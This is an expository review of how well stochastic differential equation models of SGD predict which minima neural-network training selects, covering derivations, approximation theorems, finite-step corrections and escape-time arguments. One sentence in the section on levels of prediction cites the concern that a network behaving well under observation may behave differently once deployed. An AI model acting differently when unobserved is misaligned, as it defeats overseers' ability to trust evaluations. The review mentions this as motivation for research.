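# How well stochastic differential equation models of SGD predict which solutions training selects

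## SGD, its stochastic differential equation, and the question of selection

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. It adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes, in many small steps, each estimated from a few randomly chosen training examples. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, so the data alone don't determine which solution training reaches. To explain the outcome, theorists often model SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), the kind of equation physicists use to describe a particle sliding downhill while random collisions jostle it. How well this model works depends on what it is used to predict.

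### Many parameter settings, one training loss

For each training example, a loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the correct answer. The training loss L(θ) is the average over all N examples, where θ stands for the full list of parameters. Its gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter grows, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats the step

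θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ),

where η is the learning rate, also called step size. Each such step needs a pass through all N examples. SGD instead averages the gradient over a minibatch of B examples (B is the batch size), which costs far less and gives the right answer on average. If the noise is absent and η shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a smooth descent, gradient flow.

The gradient of the loss gives its slope, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature along one direction, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. A small displacement in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss steeply at a sharp minimum but barely changes it at a flat one.

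A network with more parameters than training examples can have many minima that fit the data exactly. Suppose it has n parameters and d examples, each with a single number as its correct answer. Fitting each example exactly imposes one equation on the parameters, and d equations in n unknowns leave n − d directions free. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that, for smooth networks with n > d, the zero-loss settings form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. With a million parameters and ten thousand examples, the surface would have 990,000 dimensions. Where the gradients of the d constraints are linearly independent, the Hessian of the loss on that surface has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros. The theorem allows the surface to be empty, but Cooper also proved that it isn't for a class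 of sufficiently wide networks.

A connected surface of this kind is called a minimiser manifold. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes one source of these manifolds. Widening a network beyond the smallest width that can do the task expands a single global minimum into a connected manifold of global minima.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard networks reached zero training error on images with random labels, but their test error stayed at chance. Low training loss alone therefore can't explain why networks trained on real labels do well on new data, so theorists also look to the training method. They use the term "implicit bias" for a preference among equally good fits that comes from the method and not from the loss. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes this tie-breaking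 from regularisation, which accepts a slightly worse fit to get a simpler solution.

Implicit bias can arise without noise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) recounts that in linear regression with more parameters than examples, gradient flow converges to the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point. Every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the parameters move only within the span of those inputs. The result also holds for SGD, despite its noise. In other models, the solution depends on the details of the steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) quantifies how step size changes the solution in a simple class of deep linear networks.

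*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-parameter example of the selection an SDE would have to explain. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct answer is the input plus random noise. The expected loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)² + 1, which is lowest everywhere on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. Gradient flow would descend to the hyperbola and stop where it landed. SGD, with learning rate η = 0.01 and batch size B = 1, also reached the curve quickly, but then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started. The loss is constant along the curve, but the sharpness, 2(w₁² + w₂²), is lowest at these two points, where it is 4, compared with 8.5 at (2, ½).

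### From noisy steps to a differential equation

The derivation below follows Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*. It begins by splitting the minibatch gradient into its mean and a remainder:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηξₖ.

The remainder ξₖ is the gradient noise, the minibatch gradient minus the full gradient. It averages to zero over the random choice of minibatch. Its size and direction are summed up in the noise covariance Σ(θₖ), a matrix with the variance of the noise in each parameter on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, the extent to which the noise in two parameters moves together. On the hyperbola of the example, with B = 1,

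Σ = 4 × [ w₂²  1 ; 1  w₁² ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The total variance is 8 at (1, 1) and 17 at (2, ½), so the noise is more than twice as strong at the sharper point. It also has a direction. All of it points across the curve and none along it.

Next, swap the true noise for Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance. If zₖ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, then Σ^(1/2) zₖ has covariance Σ, where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ (the minus sign no longer matters, since zₖ is symmetric about zero). The step becomes

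θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + ηΣ(θₖ)^(1/2) zₖ.

If each step takes time η, then step k happens at time t = kη, and the first change, −η∇L, is a velocity −∇L multiplied by a duration η. The random change scales differently, because independent random changes partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of time. We can write it as (ηΣ)^(1/2) × √η zₖ, where √η zₖ has exactly the distribution of the change in a Wiener process over a time η. A Wiener process W, the mathematical form of Brownian motion, is a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and Gaussian, with variance equal to the length of the interval.

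So the Gaussian version of SGD is what a computer would produce if it solved the equation

dX = −∇L(X) dt + (ηΣ(X))^(1/2) dW

by the crudest available scheme, the Euler–Maruyama method, which holds the slope and the noise strength fixed for a time η and then updates them. The derivation runs this scheme backwards, from the discrete steps to the equation; Boffi and Slotine (2018), in *A Continuous-Time Analysis of Distributed Stochastic Gradient*, describe it in just those terms. The equation is the SDE model of SGD.

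Its first term is the drift, the steady downhill pull that gradient flow also has. The second is the diffusion, a random spreading whose strength and direction change with the position X. The learning rate stays in the diffusion term for a reason. In one unit of time SGD takes 1/η steps, each adding noise with covariance η²Σ, and the total comes to ηΣ. Smaller steps mean more kicks but less noise overall, and in the limit only gradient flow is left. (Some papers count each step as one unit of time instead, which puts η in front of the drift and η in front of Σ^(1/2). That is the same process on a slower clock.)

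### Why batch size enters through η/B

The average of B independent gradients has 1/B the variance of a single one. If C is the covariance of the gradient from one random example, then Σ = C/B, and the diffusion term becomes (η/B)^(1/2) C^(1/2) dW. Learning rate and batch size now appear only as a ratio, as Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*. For minibatches drawn without repeats from a dataset of N examples, they replace 1/B with 1/B − 1/N, a correction that is negligible when B is much smaller than N.

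Doubling both η and B leaves the SDE unchanged. The number of steps per unit of time halves and each step uses twice as many examples, so progress per pass through the data should also stay the same. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Training with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 gave a similar learning curve to training with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 640. Practitioners know this prediction as the linear scaling rule, in which the learning rate is increased by the same factor as the batch size.

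The linear scaling rule is weaker support for the SDE than it looks. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, built an example in which the rule holds for every learning rate and batch size although the process never comes close to its SDE. The rule also fails in practice at large learning rates and at small batch sizes, and Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*. Part of the reason is that the learning rate η sets the length of the step as well as the scale of the noise, and a larger batch can offset only the noise. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η, a limit that depends on η alone.

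### What the derivation takes for granted

The SDE updates the gradient and noise continuously, while SGD updates them once per step. The two agree only if neither changes much within a step, and the theorems that guarantee agreement require smaller learning rates than practitioners use.

The usual argument for Gaussian noise is the central limit theorem, by which an average over many independent examples is roughly Gaussian. This argument works for large batches but gives no support at B = 1. A second argument applies when steps are small. The noise from many steps then accumulates before the parameters have moved far, and the sum can be nearly Gaussian even if the individual terms are not. This is why the approximation that Li, Tai and E prove does not require Gaussian noise at each step. The second argument weakens as η grows, because fewer steps contribute to the sum.

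A related assumption is that only the mean and covariance of the noise matter. The SDE leaves out higher moments, which reflect features such as skew and rare, very large kicks. If a few exceptional minibatches determined which valley training ended in, the equation would not capture this. Li, Malladi and Arora separate the two kinds of failure by comparing both SGD and the SDE with the discrete Gaussian iteration. Its distance from SGD measures the effect of non-Gaussian noise, and its distance from the SDE measures the effect of finite steps.

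Ordinary practice directly violates the assumption that draws are independent. Most training code shuffles the dataset, works through every example once (an epoch), and shuffles again. Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, points out that modeling the noise as a Wiener process assumes all future data is new, while SGD reuses examples from the second epoch on. Even within one epoch the noise is not independent. If the parameters stayed fixed and the minibatches were of equal size, the gradient errors over an epoch would cancel exactly, because the minibatches together make up the dataset, whereas independent errors would leave a random remainder. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) concludes that no existing diffusion result applies to SGD as people run it in practice.

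It isn't yet clear how much this matters. Li, Malladi and Arora compared SGD with an algorithm that simulates its SDE, and found a negligible gap in performance whether they shuffled the data or drew examples with replacement. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't show that SGD and the SDE end in the same region of parameter space. Perko replaces the Wiener process with an "epoched" Brownian motion that repeats or reshuffles its increments. The convergence theorems for it cover only losses with a single minimum, so they can't show which of several minima SGD selects.

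All of this concerns plain SGD. Many large language models are trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) notes that Adam's implicit bias still lacks a rigorous account.

### The Langevin model

A simpler equation often stands in for the SDE model. Assume that the noise is Gaussian with the same strength σ² everywhere and in every direction, so that Σ is σ² times the identity matrix. The result is the Langevin model,

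dX = −∇L(X) dt + (ησ²)^(1/2) dW,

which describes a particle in a fluid at constant temperature. Its appeal is an explicit answer. If the loss rises fast enough far away for the process to settle, its stationary distribution, the distribution that it keeps once it has reached it, has density proportional to exp(−2L/(ησ²)). Only the loss matters, and ησ² acts as the temperature.

Minibatch noise is quite different from Langevin noise near a perfect fit. With squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to the error on that example. Wojtowytsch (2021) stresses in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type Part II* that when the network fits every example exactly, all these gradients are zero, and so is the noise. SGD then stops, while a Langevin particle would keep moving over the minimiser manifold. On the hyperbola, the noise persists because fresh label noise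 makes a perfect fit impossible, but it acts only across the curve, whereas Langevin noise would act equally strongly across and along it.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, study an intermediate case in which the noise covariance is constant but may differ between directions. They also assume that the loss is a quadratic bowl, so the stationary distribution is Gaussian. They defend these assumptions for a small region around a minimum and say that the early search phase often violates them. The bowl must also curve upwards in every direction, but by Cooper's count the loss of an overparameterised network has n − d directions in which it doesn't. Results proved for the Langevin model or the quadratic bowl therefore need a separate argument before they can be applied to the general SDE, let alone to SGD.

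### Four levels of prediction

At a minimum, an SDE might match SGD's average behavior. The SDE is a weak approximation of SGD if smooth quantities, such as the loss, have nearly the same average over many runs of SGD at step k as over many runs of the SDE at time kη. Li, Tai and E explain that comparing individual runs would make no sense because the two processes draw on unrelated sources of randomness.

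Practitioners care more about summary figures such as test accuracy. The classical theory covers only smooth quantities, so it doesn't cover accuracy, which jumps whenever a prediction flips from wrong to right. Experiments can still compare the accuracy of SGD and the SDE. A third target is where training ends, that is, which part of the minimiser manifold it reaches and the curvature there. The last is the learned function, meaning the network's output on every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data.

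Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. An equation that correctly placed the end of training at (1, 1) on the hyperbola would have predicted the region and the curvature but nothing about behaviour, because every point on the curve computes the same function. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that predictors with equally strong held-out performance can behave very differently in deployment, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields. An SDE could therefore predict test accuracy exactly without predicting behaviour in deployment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers differences in deployment behaviour the most important, because a network that behaved well under observation may behave differently once deployed, depending on which of several equally well-fitting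 algorithms training found. Evidence for an SDE model has to be weighed separately at each of the four levels, and most of the published evidence concerns the first three.

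## What the approximation theorems guarantee

The mathematical case for the SDE model rests on a theorem by Li, Tai and E. Fix a time T and choose a test function g, which can be any quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters and grows no faster than a power of their size. Start SGD and the SDE at the same point and run both for time T, which takes SGD T/η steps. Then there is a constant C, independent of η, such that at every step k

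|E g(θₖ) − E g(X(kη))| ≤ Cη,

where E is the average over runs. Halving the learning rate halves the bound. Mathematicians call this a weak approximation of order 1, because the error shrinks with the first power of η. The test functions include all polynomials, so the means, variances and higher moments of the parameters all converge.

The theorem assumes that SGD draws its minibatches independently and that each minibatch gradient changes at a limited rate as the parameters move. Li, Malladi and Arora note that deep networks often violate the second condition. Normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, can make the derivatives unbounded, but the condition still holds if the parameters stay bounded and away from zero.

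The proof first compares one step of SGD with the SDE run for time η. The SGD step changes the parameters by −η∇L on average, and the change has second moments η²(Σ + ∇L∇Lᵀ) and third moments of order η³. The SDE produces a change with the same moments, up to errors of order η². The proof then replaces the SGD steps with stretches of the SDE, one at a time. A run of total time T has T/η steps, and each replacement adds an error of at most a constant times η², so the total error is of order η. Skew and heavy tails in the gradient noise affect only the third and higher moments, whose contributions add up to order η² over the whole run.

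### The second-order equation

The largest error in a single step is in its average, because SGD holds the slope fixed for the whole step. Following the slope continuously for a time η moves the parameters by −η∇L + (η²/2)∇²L∇L, where ∇²L is the Hessian, and SGD has no counterpart to the second term. That term equals (η²/4)∇‖∇L‖², so an extra drift of −(η/4)∇‖∇L‖² cancels it:

dX = −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²) dt + (ηΣ)^(1/2) dW.

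Li, Tai and E proved that this second-order equation has an error of at most Cη², under somewhat stronger smoothness conditions. For example, if L = λθ²/2 and ηλ = 0.5, one step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.5. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by 0.61 and the corrected flow by 0.54.

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, gave a second interpretation of the extra term, as a penalty on large gradients. Gradient descent on L behaves roughly like gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², an effect they called implicit gradient regularization. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), the penalty biases learning towards paths with low gradient norms. The penalty can't favour one point of a minimiser manifold over another, because the gradient is zero everywhere on the manifold. It can only affect which minimiser training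 reaches by changing the path there.

The interpretation also holds only for small steps. If the gradient is at most M within a distance R of the starting point, Barrett and Dherin's bound on the learning rate is proportional to R/M. A correction that brings the equation closer to SGD may explain little about why SGD generalises well. When Li, Malladi and Arora increased batch size and learning rate together until the first-order SDE stopped matching SGD, SGD's performance fell but the SDE's stayed good.

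### Why the guarantee says little about selection

The theorem fixes T first and then lets η shrink, so it doesn't cover effects that take ever longer to appear as η shrinks. Noise with covariance ηΣ builds up a variance of about ηT over a time T, so it takes a time of order 1/η to move the parameters a fixed distance. In the two-parameter network, SGD reaches the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 within a fixed time, but its slow drift along the curve to (1, 1) takes longer than any fixed T once η is small enough. Theories of that drift therefore let the time grow as η shrinks.

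Even within a fixed T, the constant C can be very large. Li, Tai and E say that it depends on g, T, the number of parameters and the smoothness of the gradients, but they don't estimate it closely. In *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out that a factor in bounds of this kind can grow exponentially with both T and the curvature. This growth matters on a ridge between two valleys, where a small difference can decide which valley training enters. If the loss curves downwards across the ridge with curvature −1, a small displacement grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, in a time of 10. With a constant of that size, the theorem would guarantee an error below 0.1 only for learning rates under about 0.000005.

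For losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, Li, Shen and colleagues give error bounds that don't grow with T, because the slope pulls diverging paths back together. *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* (Keslin and Wu, 2026) goes further and bounds the largest gap along a whole path between SGD and a Gaussian process, even with heavy-tailed noise. But a loss of this kind has only one minimum, so these theorems don't address which of several minima SGD selects.

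The most serious difficulty is that the theorem doesn't single out the SDE. Li, Malladi and Arora stress that SGD becomes gradient flow as η goes to zero. Full-batch gradient descent and the SDE do too. Ankirchner and Perko (2024) conclude in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent* that gradient flow, which has no noise, is also a first-order approximation of SGD. So is an SDE with almost any smooth noise term in place of Σ^(1/2), including the Langevin model. The same theorem covers all of these equations, even though they can make opposite predictions about where training ends in the long run.

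Ankirchner and Perko compared such models by computing the coefficient of η in each model's error. In linear regression, the most accurate model depended on the batch size and the data. With Gaussian inputs, an SDE with constant noise was more accurate than one whose noise varied with position, as SGD's does. With small batches or heavy-tailed inputs, the SDE with varying noise was more accurate. Gradient flow was more accurate than both for large enough batches, but the batch size required grew with the time SGD spent fluctuating around the minimum. Their formulas describe the limit of small η and don't provide an error estimate at any particular learning rate.

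The second-order theorem is better at distinguishing a correct Σ from an incorrect one, because a mistake in Σ changes averages by an amount of order η, which is too large for an error bound of order η². The theorem still applies only to a T fixed in advance.

### What a finite step changes

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, studied SGD with a fixed learning rate η. They took the exact rule for how one SGD step changes the distribution of the parameters and expanded it in powers of η. In one dimension, the spreading term at order η² contains D + (∇L)², where D is the variance of the gradient noise, while the corresponding term for the SDE contains only D. They conclude that the SDE omits a contribution of the same order as the diffusion it keeps.

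Over a time η, the SDE's drift moves the parameter by about −η∇L, which already adds η²(∇L)² to the second moment. By the moment formulas of Li, Tai and E, the second moments of a single step of SGD and the SDE agree up to order η³, while their means differ at order η². Ignashin and colleagues' worked example is still exact, and it holds regardless of which term is called missing.

In the example, each minibatch has the loss Gθ + ½Hθ² (plus a constant), with G and H drawn independently. The slope G has mean zero and variance d. The curvature H has mean λ and variance Γ. One step of SGD takes θ to (1 − ηH)θ − ηG, so

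E θₖ₊₁² = [(1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ] E θₖ² + η²d.

The second moment settles down only if the square bracket is below 1, which means ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ). For the SDE, whose noise has variance d + Γθ², the second moment obeys

d(E X²)/dt = −(2λ − ηΓ) E X² + ηd,

and it settles down whenever ηΓ < 2λ. Between the two limits, the SDE predicts a finite variance and SGD doesn't have one. Take η = 0.1, λ = 10 and Γ = 150:

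| Process | Long-run variance | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | ηd / (2λ − ηλ² − ηΓ), if finite | none; the second moment grows 1.5 times per step |
| First-order SDE | ηd / (2λ − ηΓ) | 0.02d |
| Second-order SDE | ηd / (2λ + ηλ² − ηΓ) | about 0.007d |

The second-order equation predicts SGD's variance less accurately than the first-order one here. Its extra drift pulls the parameter towards the minimum more strongly, which reduces the variance, while SGD's finite steps increase it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the variances of SGD and the two equations are all of order η and, when η is small, differ only at order η².

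With these numbers ηλ = 1, so full-batch gradient descent would reach the minimum in one step. The growth comes entirely from the variation in curvature between minibatches. About 41% of minibatches have a curvature below 0 or above 20, and a step on one of these increases the distance from the minimum (ignoring G). Steps on the others reduce it, and a typical run shrinks its displacement by about a third per step. The second moment grows because rare runs have long streaks of minibatches that increase the distance. SGD may therefore not leave this minimum quickly, but its fluctuations are much larger than the SDE predicts. With the same λ and Γ, SGD has a finite variance for learning rates below 0.08, and the SDE for rates below 0.133.

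The size of (∇L)² relative to the noise also matters in a theorem by Li, Malladi and Arora about networks with normalisation layers and weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. They assume that both SGD and the SDE reach an equilibrium. If the squared gradient exceeds the total noise variance on average in SGD's equilibrium, SGD and the SDE must differ by more than a factor of √2 in at least one of three long-run averages: the squared size of the parameters, the squared gradient or the noise variance.

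Ignashin and colleagues tested their discrete formula on a language model with 6.6 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They started 50 independent SGD runs from one trained state and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 directions of greatest curvature. The spread soon plateaued in these directions. At η = 0.001, the SDE and the discrete formula gave plateaus within 3% of each other. At η = 0.01, the SDE predicted a plateau about 23% below the measured one, while the discrete formula had a median error below 10%. The researchers fitted a single constant at the smallest learning rate and used it for the others.

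The gap is about the size the algebra implies. Without the Γ terms, the SDE's prediction is too low by a fraction ηλ/2, which is 23–28% at η = 0.01 for curvatures between 46 and 56. At η = 0.05, the learning rate used to train the network, ηλ would exceed 2 in all 20 directions, and the discrete formula would give no finite plateau. The experiment confirms the mismatch at learning rates below the one used in training. It covers the spread around one point over at most 1,000 steps, which leaves open whether the mismatch changes the solution that training reaches.

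Their proposed remedy adds the missing term to the noise, replacing D with D + (∇L)². In the one-dimensional model, this gives exactly SGD's long-run variance and stability condition. The remedy fails for full-batch gradient descent, which is deterministic (D = 0), because the modified equation is still random wherever the gradient is nonzero.

### Building curvature into the equation

Li, Shen and colleagues looked for an SDE that leaves minima and saddle points when SGD does. The standard SDEs can fail to do this. For L = (x² + y²)/2 and η = 2.1, each step of SGD multiplies the average position by −1.1, so SGD leaves the minimum in growing oscillations, but both the first-order and the second-order SDE settle around it. For L = (x² − y²)/2 with the same η, each step multiplies the average y-coordinate by 3.1, so SGD moves away from the saddle point. The correction in the second-order SDE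 reverses the drift along y and keeps the process near the saddle.

Their Hessian-aware equation changes both the drift and the noise. Along a direction with curvature λ and constant noise variance σ², it reads

dX = (1/η) log(1 − ηλ) X dt + s dW, with s² = −2σ² log(1 − ηλ) / (λ(2 − ηλ)).

Over a time η, this drift multiplies X by exactly 1 − ηλ, as a step of gradient descent does. The noise also has to be corrected, because the drift shrinks or stretches it as it accumulates, whereas SGD adds its noise all at once at the end of a step. With both corrections, the equation has the same long-run variance as SGD, ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)).

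On a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise, the equation reproduces the distribution of SGD at every step, provided the noise covariance has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian. For other losses, it is a second-order approximation. When the loss is convex, its error bound is of order η² and does not depend on the largest curvature, while the second-order equation's bound grows with the square of that curvature.

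The logarithm limits the range of learning rates. At ηλ = 1 it is infinite, so the equation is undefined for the values in Ignashin and colleagues' example. Above 1 it is complex, so the model's parameters have imaginary parts.

Other limits come from SDEs in general. An SDE has only a drift and a diffusion to adjust, and these can't satisfy all the conditions for an exact match from order η³ onwards. Li, Shen and colleagues therefore drop every correction that involves third derivatives of the loss or changes in the noise covariance. Those quantities describe how curvature and noise vary from place to place, and only that variation distinguishes (1, 1) from (2, ½) on the hyperbola. Li, Shen and colleagues also construct a quadratic loss for which no linear SDE matches SGD at any learning rate. The noise there acts in only some directions, which don't line up with the Hessian's eigenvectors.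 One step of SGD spreads the parameters only in the noisy directions, but in continuous time the drift immediately carries the noise into the others.

### Sampling without replacement

All these approximations assume independent minibatches, which shuffled training does not provide. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed shuffled training directly. Suppose an epoch consists of m minibatches with losses L₁, …, Lₘ. They proved that, for small learning rates, the average position after one epoch lies close to gradient flow on the modified loss

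L + (η/4m)(‖∇L₁‖² + … + ‖∇Lₘ‖²).

The average is over all orders of the minibatches. The penalty equals the earlier (η/4)‖∇L‖² plus a term that measures how much the minibatch gradients disagree. If the network fits every example exactly, all these gradients vanish and the penalty is again zero at every such solution. If the labels contain noise that no parameter setting can fit, the disagreement along the valley of the two-parameter network grows with w₁² + w₂², so the penalty would be lower at (1, 1) than at (2, ½). The average path would then tend toward the flatter point, even without random wandering.

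Shuffling also weakens the randomness. Because the gradient errors cancel over an epoch to first order in η, the sequence of minibatches matters only at order η², as does the penalty. Smith and colleagues therefore expect the variance between runs to matter less than SDE accounts imply. They also added the penalty to the loss explicitly and trained at a small learning rate, and test accuracy matched that of training at a large one. This shows that the penalty can produce the benefit, but not whether it does so when SGD runs at a large learning rate.

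The proof requires ηm to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. With 50,000 examples, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, ηm is about 39.

A full SDE theory for shuffled training doesn't exist yet. Existing proofs assume that, given the current parameters, the next step doesn't depend on earlier draws. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (Perko, 2025) points out that this assumption fails once training reuses examples. Perko's equations are driven by epoched Brownian motion, but their noise has the same strength everywhere, and Perko doesn't prove that their solutions stay close to SGD.

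## Predictions from long-run distributions and escape times

The approximation theorems apply over a fixed time as the learning rate shrinks. The theorists who first used the SDE to explain selection instead kept the learning rate fixed, let time go to infinity, and worked out where the process would spend most of its time.

### Why wide basins hold more probability

The stationary density of the Langevin model is proportional to exp(−2L/(ησ²)). This is a Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−L/T), with temperature T = ησ²/2. Because σ² is inversely proportional to B, the temperature is proportional to η/B.

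Suppose a loss with one parameter has two equally deep minima, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 100. At a distance x from a minimum with curvature λ, the loss is λx²/2 higher than at the minimum, so the density around that minimum is a bell curve with variance T/λ. The area under the curve is proportional to its width, √(T/λ). The wide basin therefore holds √100 = 10 times as much probability as the sharp one.

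Jastrzębski and colleagues derived a ratio of this kind for two minima A and B with any number of parameters:

p(A)/p(B) = √(det H_B / det H_A) × exp((L_B − L_A)/T),

where det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Small differences in width multiply. If B is twice as sharp as A in each of 20 directions, A holds 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much probability.

The exponential factor depends on the difference in depth between the minima, and it is the only factor that depends on temperature. Suppose the sharp minimum in the one-parameter example is deeper by 0.01. At T = 0.01 the wide basin is still 3.7 times as probable as the sharp one, but at T = 0.001 the sharp one is about 2,200 times as probable as the wide one. If both minima fit the data exactly, as they can in an overparameterised network, the exponential equals 1. Under the Gibbs distribution, the wide basin is then more probable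 by the same ratio at every learning rate and batch size.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the same trade-off between depth and width from Bayesian statistics, where the evidence for a model is the probability of the training data averaged over the model's possible parameters. Deep, wide minima contribute most to this evidence. Smith and Le proposed that minibatch noise drives SGD towards minima with large evidence, so an intermediate batch size should work best. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and the best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. This supports η/B as the controlling quantity, but η/B controls every SDE with Σ = C/B, whether or not its long-run distribution is Gibbs. Smith and Le knew that minibatch noise is neither constant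 nor equal in all directions, and relied on earlier experiments in which it had a similar effect. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, likewise conjectured that SGD concentrates on flat minima of large volume, as the Langevin equation does.

### Escape when the noise grows with curvature

The preference for wide basins also shows up in how long the process stays in each. The physicist Hendrik Kramers studied how long a jostled particle takes to climb out of a well. In one dimension, the mean time is

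τ ≈ (2π/√(λμ)) × exp(h/T),

where λ is the curvature at the bottom, −μ the curvature at the top of the barrier, and h the barrier's height. The formula holds when h is several times T. With constant noise and equal barriers, the process stays 10 times as long in the basin with curvature 1 as in the one with curvature 100, in agreement with the Gibbs ratio.

Minibatch noise tends to be stronger where the loss curves more. With squared error, an example contributes noise in the same direction in which it makes the loss curve. A common simplification sets the noise variance to cλ, for some constant c. The temperature in a basin is then ηcλ/2, and the curvature enters the exponent:

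τ ∝ exp(2h/(ηcλ)).

Suppose two basins have curvatures 1 and 2 and the same barrier height, which is 20 times the temperature of the flatter basin. The sharper basin has twice the temperature, so the barrier is 10 times its temperature. The process therefore leaves the sharper basin about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times faster. With constant noise, it would leave √2 times faster. If the curvatures are 1 and 100 and the barrier is five times the temperature of the sharper basin, the ratio of escape rates exceeds 10²⁰⁰.

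Zhu and colleagues (2018), whose explanation Jastrzębski and colleagues adopt, attributed escape from sharp minima to this alignment between noise and curvature. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) developed this explanation into a quantitative theory in which SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones. The number of steps needed to escape also grows exponentially with B/η, so large batches or small learning rates can trap SGD in the basin it enters.

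The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumed noise. In one dimension, the exponent is the integral of 2L′/(ησ²) from the bottom of the basin to the top of the barrier, so the noise matters along the whole path. The noise variance can't be proportional to curvature all the way, because the curvature is negative at the top and a variance can't be negative. Wojtowytsch points out that the Hessian of an overparameterised network typically has negative eigenvalues even arbitrarily close to a perfect fit.

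If the variance is instead proportional to the loss, σ² = cL, the same integral gives

τ ∝ (L_top/L_bottom)^(2/(ηc)).

The survey *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) credits Mori and colleagues (2021) with a power law of this kind. As the loss at the bottom approaches zero, the escape time becomes infinite, however sharp the minimum. Differences in escape time can then select among imperfect fits along the way, but not among perfect ones. (Heavy-tailed noise would change the picture again, since one large jump could clear a basin in a time that, according to *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), depends on its width and not on the barrier's height.)

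An SDE can favour flat minima even without escape. Wojtowytsch analysed an SDE whose noise is proportional to the loss and equal in all directions. Below a threshold learning rate, every stationary distribution lies entirely on the minimiser manifold. As the learning rate falls to the threshold from above, the stationary distribution approaches one that favours flat points, but by a different measure of flatness from that of the Gibbs distribution. With two curved directions, Langevin noise gives equal weight to a point with curvatures 1 and 100 and a point with curvatures 10 and 10, because the weight depends only on the product of the curvatures. Noise proportional to the loss gives the second point 2.6 times the density of the first. At very small learning rates, Wojtowytsch expects SGD to converge to a minimum near its starting point.

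Kramers' formula also requires positive curvature in every direction at the minimum, which a minimiser manifold lacks. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, extended it to connected sets of minima by replacing curvature with volume. If the volume of parameters with loss below s shrinks roughly like s^ℓ, the mean time to leave is proportional to T^(ℓ − d/2) × exp(h/T) for d parameters, up to logarithmic factors. With two parameters, the exponent ℓ, called the learning coefficient, is normally 1 for an isolated minimum and ½ for a closed curve of minima. With equal barriers, lowering T by a factor of 100 therefore makes the mean time to leave the curve ten times longer relative to the mean time to leave the isolated minimum.

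This theorem covers constant noise that is equal in all directions. Wang and Zhu note that extending it to SGD would require controlling the diffusion approximation over the whole transition time. That time grows exponentially as η falls and far exceeds the times the approximation theorems cover.

### Flatness depends on the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised the more basic objection that rescaling the parameters can change the curvature at a minimum without changing the function the network computes. In the two-parameter network, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 moves the parameters from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and raises the sharpness from 4 to about 200, but the product w₁w₂ stays the same. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalises.

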